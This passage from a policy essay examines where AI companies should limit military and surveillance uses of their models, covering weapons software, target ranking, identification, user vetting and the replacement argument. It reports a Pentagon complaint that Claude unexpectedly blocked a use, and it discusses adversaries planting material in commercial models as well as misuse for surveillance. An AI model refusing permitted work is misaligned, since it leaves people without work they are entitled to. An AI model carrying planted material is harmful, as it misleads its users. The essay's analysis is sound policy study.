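| Supply and office work | Little for a large army; more for a lone buyer evading trade controls | Indirect; mostly reversible | Poor, because requests look like ordinary business | Easy | Export controls, which are weak across borders |
| Reading and translating intelligence | A lot of scale | From nothing to a mistaken strike | Poor | Easy | Review rules in some armies; little in a police state |
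| Identifying people | A lot | Arrest or death; nobody can make a name secret again | Fair for bulk work, poor for single searches | Easy | Weak, and often written by the state that does the harm |
| Planning | Some, mostly for staffs without specialists | Indirect; reversible until the order goes out | Fair | Easy | Strong, since a commander decides |
| Choosing targets | Speed; the effect on accuracy is unknown | Death | None on a classified network | Seven months for the Pentagon | Strong on paper; depends on review time |
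| Cyber operations | A lot, and the best measured | Systems recover; stolen data stays stolen | Fair, but attacks resemble security testing | Harder for a few months | Criminal law, which is weak across borders |
| Weapons software | A lot for people who already have the hardware | Death; finished code keeps working | Fair, unless users hide the purpose | Hardest | Strong for licensed makers, absent for armed groups |

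Weapons software is a good place to draw the line. The harm is severe, substitutes for the models are still much worse, and no authority restrains a group like the one in Yemen. A company also loses few legitimate customers by refusing to write it, since most people who ask for missile guidance software are building missiles.

But models may add as much harm or more when they are used to identify people, which does at least as badly as weapons software on the first two tests and has far more victims. Nobody has shown that a weapon with guidance software from a language model has killed anyone. Surveillance units have used Claude's profiles and programs on thousands of named people, although the record seldom shows what happened to them afterwards. The strongest argument against prohibiting surveillance work comes from the fourth test, because a surveillance office can switch to a free model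 and lose almost nothing.

Cyber operations fall between these two. The added harm is large, and a company's refusal gives defenders a few months to fix their systems. Supply and planning fail most of the tests, and banning either would prevent little harm while inconveniencing supply staff.

### Five requests

To see what a line at weapons covers, one can run five requests through it.

In the first case, a user pastes in the transcript of an intercepted phone call and asks for an English translation. The rule permits this because a translation is not a weapon, even if an officer uses it an hour later to justify a strike. The company usually cannot tell whether the transcript is from a real intercept or a film script.

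A staff officer might upload 300 target files and ask a model to rank them for a commander, who will approve each strike. Whether a usage policy forbids this depends on its wording. A ban on autonomous weapons does not cover the request, because a person decides on each strike. A ban on software that operates weapons does not cover it either if the model only writes a list. Anthropic's public policy includes "targeting" among the things such software may not do, so it would probably cover a program that ranked targets automatically, but perhaps not a single ranked list in a chat.

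Next, a city's police want a program that reads the licence plate of each car that passes a camera and stores it with the time and place. A few months of these records show where a driver sleeps and prays, and whom they visit. A policy that draws its line at weapons would permit this program, though the surveillance rules in several companies' policies may prohibit it, depending on whether the drivers have consented and what counts as tracking.

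A purchasing manager then asks who sells magnetic-field sensors in bulk and requests help drafting the enquiry. The rule applies only if it covers procurement, as OpenAI's 2025 policy did, and the manager says the sensors are for a weapon. The Moscow design bureau's requests looked just like this.

Last, an engineer wants to tune a program that steers a small aircraft towards a moving vehicle. The rule was written for this case, and it clearly applies if the aircraft carries explosives. But a courier firm could need nearly the same program to land a delivery drone on a moving van. In Anthropic's drone tests, the most successful model often wrote a method that textbooks have taught for decades, called proportional navigation, which turns the aircraft until its bearing to the target stops changing. Anthropic expects its new classifiers for weapons work to be imperfect because the engineering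 has so many peaceful uses.

So the rule clearly covers only one of the five requests, the guidance program, and it works there only if the engineer is open about the program's purpose. It covers the target ranking and the sensors only under some wordings, and it does not cover the intercept or the licence plates.

### Clear rules and narrow ones

A fair argument for drawing the line at weapons is that they are easy to recognize. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons covers systems that select and attack targets without human supervision, a definition narrow enough to manage, according to Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*. Surveillance is much harder to define. Emelia Probasco, who co-wrote the Georgetown study on decision support, told the magazine that "whole armies of lawyers" are working out what illegal surveillance of Americans means.

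The counterargument is that a narrow rule is also easy to comply with. Peter Asaro, who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, points to Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems. Both produce long lists of targets for a person to approve, so neither counts as an autonomous weapon, but Asaro argues that they have in effect automated targeting.

A defender of the narrow rule could answer that a broad one would be worse, because people would disagree about what breaks it. Asaro's own remarks partly support this. He told Scientific American that asking an AI to look through any mass collection of data is mass surveillance "by simple definition". By that definition, a human rights group would be doing mass surveillance if it had a model search a million leaked flight records for deportation flights.

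A rule between the two should be possible. It could forbid using a model to nominate or rank people for attack, no matter who signs the list afterwards. That would be about as clear as a ban on autonomous weapons and would cover what Asaro objects to. But it would also rule out work that armies regard as ordinary staff duty, and no company could check whether an army complied on a classified network.

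### Leaving it to governments

The Pentagon holds that elected authorities and the law should decide, but its practical argument is stronger than this constitutional one. A senior official complained in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) of considerable grey area around Anthropic's two limits. The official called it unworkable to negotiate individual uses with a company, or to find that Claude had unexpectedly blocked one. Officers preparing an operation do need to know beforehand what their software will do.

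Asaro offers two readings of this complaint. Surveillance may have become impossible to define, or officials may want to use AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons without saying so. Public evidence doesn't show which reading is right, and each could be true of different officials.

Amodei's reply is better. He argues that lawmakers did not foresee what AI would do to surveillance. The Pentagon can already collect social media posts and concealed-carry permits, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). Scientific American compares the problem with the bulk collection of phone records that Edward Snowden revealed. The government defended that collection by arguing that a list of calls deserved less protection than their contents. That distinction made more sense when analysts had to study the lists by hand.

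If the law is out of date, however, the obvious remedy is for the legislature to change it, and a company's contract is a poor substitute. Anthropic itself recommends that democracies check whether their laws are adequate for surveillance that no longer needs many analysts, and update them if not. Until they do, a company can either leave the gap in the law open or fill it by making rules for people who never elected it.

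The argument also depends on the government's own controls working. A Pentagon strategy of January 2026 set up a board that can waive non-statutory testing requirements, and directed the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release. In June a presidential memorandum called for reliable, controllable AI, but Kane and Chaudhry point out that it neither made any office responsible for this nor directed money to it. They also write that when the Pentagon let more suppliers onto its most secret networks in May, it did not add matching capacity to evaluate them or review their legal use. So the answer to the fifth test, whether command already governs a use, is weaker than the Pentagon's directives suggest.

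The argument mostly fails outside democracies. "All lawful uses" is a reasonable standard where courts can overrule the police. In Iran, profiling dissidents is the job of lawful agencies. Mali's law requires a court order for some records, but the program that writes the dossiers there skips that step. A company that sells worldwide and promises to follow the law has to specify which country's law it will follow.

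*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) criticises company rules on different grounds. It argues that developers choose the risk categories, set the thresholds and then judge their own safeguards sufficient, so the companies whose conduct is in question decide which risks society should tolerate. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to a defence department that writes the directive, waives the tests and investigates its own strikes. Both problems call for an outside body that can read the logs, such as a court, an inspector general or a parliamentary committee.

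### Moving the line upstream

Some critics think the debate starts too late in the process. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that policymakers worried so much about hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that they neglected how armies were already using AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR). As an example, it cites a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Almost no model had passed that threshold at the time, and the rule did not cover military uses of smaller ones.

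Events have supported their main point. They quoted the Navy's chief information officer, who said that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases". Less than two years later, Central Command was using Claude in a war. Anthropic has since found far more misuse for surveillance than for building missiles, though what it finds depends partly on where it looks.

The remedies Khlaaf and colleagues propose are less convincing. They locate much of the danger in personal data inside the models' training data, and want policymakers to consider removing it and keeping military AI separate from commercial models. But the later tests suggest that models identify people mostly from what the user gives them or what they find online. Anthropic's models showed no sign of having memorised the tweets they used to locate people, and the people in its account-linking test were invented,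 so they could not have been in the training data. A model that had never seen a private person's details could probably identify that person nearly as well.

Another of their proposals fits the evidence better. They want to limit the flow of personal data, including sales by brokers, to anyone who could use it for targeting. This would make every model less useful for finding people, including models that no company controls. It would not help in a country like Mali, where the state takes the data from the phone companies.

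Separate military models would address a different concern, which is that an adversary could plant material in a commercial model. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that this is possible because nobody can trace all the text and labour that go into such a model. Planted material could make the answers a planning staff gets unreliable, but it has little to do with the harm the staff does to others. Khlaaf and colleagues concede that a purely military model would still make mistakes and leak its training data.

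Drawing the line upstream of weapons would also restrict honest users. The skills used to unmask a dissident can also be used to find a missing hiker, a war criminal or the owner of a shell company, whereas weaponeering software has few such uses. A workable upstream rule would therefore have to consider scale and purpose, for example by prohibiting bulk profiling of people without their consent while allowing single searches with a stated reason. Detection would work reasonably well for bulk profiling, since a customer who sends 25 posts at a time for political labels is easy to distinguish from someone looking for a missing relative.

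### Choosing users instead of uses

Kapoor and colleagues distinguish between limits on who may use a model and limits on what people may use it for. Limits on users are attractive for military work because it is often easier to check a customer's identity than their intentions. If a company knows that an account belongs to a licensed drone manufacturer in Norway, it doesn't have to guess what a steering program is for. Anthropic already takes this approach in part for computer security.

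People get around this approach, as users in the blocked countries did. Vetting also fails against people who mix legitimate work with harmful work. Most of the accounts linked to the Russian drone swarm did only ordinary freelance work, so a check of their history would have found nothing wrong.

A rule about who may use a model doesn't restrict what customers do with it once they are approved. The United States Central Command would pass any American company's vetting, and the most lethal targeting failure in this field happened there. Limits on users are better suited to keeping capability from outsiders, such as the Yemeni group, than to restraining a trusted army. They also burden people because of their nationality, since a student in Tehran loses access to the model along with the security service.

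Both kinds of limit can work together if the company reserves the strictest checks for the few capabilities that other models do not yet offer. Serious identity checks for every customer would cost a lot and would mostly restrict access to help that a free model can also give.

### The replacement argument

One objection to all these lines is that refusal achieves little. If the user can go to a rival or download a model, the harm happens anyway and the company only loses a customer. This is often true of military uses, as the Pentagon's replacement of Claude showed. Refusal did delay the department somewhat, because Claude was part of several systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of a BBC report. The next company's refusal will have less effect, since the Pentagon now has several suppliers.

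The argument is strongest for translation, summaries and identifying people, and weakest for weapons software, where Kimi K3 was far behind Opus 5. It applies to particular uses at a particular time, so a company that relies on it should test the substitute.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examined the safety frameworks in which companies set out how they handle severe risks. Of the 13 organisations that had published one by October 2025, at least six referred to competitors' models. Anthropic and OpenAI said they might relax their own safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI promised to remain more protective than the rival and to announce the change.

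Williams and colleagues write that to justify relaxing its safeguards in response to a rival, a company has to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that doing so would not raise the total risk. Companies struggle to measure their own models and safeguards, let alone a competitor's. Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone can download and test them, as Anthropic did with Kimi K3.

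A supplier can add harm even when an equal substitute exists. Some risks grow with the number of users. Two security services that screen a million people each will accuse about twice as many innocent people as one. Models can also do more in combination. The Chinese user who planned attacks on air defences had Claude write the software and connected that software to another model on an internal network. Williams and colleagues add that no airline could persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules by pointing out that a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulators instead require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones.

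*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a blunter, moral objection. It compares the argument to the reasoning of a laboratory that tolerates a 1 percent monthly chance of causing a pandemic because another laboratory is equally careless. It also points out that if ten companies each raise a risk by 1 percent in a month, the total rises by 10 percent. The comparison fits best where each supplier adds a new danger, and less well where one customer wants one job done, since a phone call that one model has translated does no more harm if a second model translates it again.

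Companies would have to coordinate to stop that kind of customer. Suppose five companies sell a model good enough for a surveillance office. If one refuses, the office can buy from another, and this stays true until all five refuse. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its own decision makes no difference while others are still selling, although together they could stop the office, provided no open-weight model is good enough.

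In the earlier example, a rule against unmasking people prevented only 2.7 units of harm because 90 percent of the users could switch. If all suppliers adopted the rule, and open-weight developers found a way to build it in, so that 60 percent could not switch, it would prevent 16.2 units. The rule against weapons software could prevent at most 9 units, even if users had no substitutes. A line at weapons may therefore be the best rule for a company acting alone but a poor one for an industry or a government that can bind everybody.

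Binding everybody is hard once a model's files are public, because nobody can recall them. Refusing users can also make their work harder to monitor, a drawback that supporters of refusal seldom mention. Anthropic could describe the surveillance offices in China and Iran because they used its service. When such a user moves to a model on an office computer, the company's investigators can no longer see the work.

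Delay is still useful if someone uses the time. If attackers have to wait five months for a model that is good at finding software flaws, defenders have five months to repair their systems. The same delay does little to protect a dissident whose posts will still be online when the open-weight model arrives. For a missile project that takes years, a delay of a few months matters only if the group was short of time or if customs officers use the delay to intercept the parts.

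Governments that want to act before release also need to know which models to worry about. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes the strictest testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones and lighter measures for those well below. That comparison has to be made separately for each use. Kimi K3 is well behind the best closed models on drone guidance but almost level with them on locating people from their posts, so an evaluator who looked only at weapons would give it only a light check.
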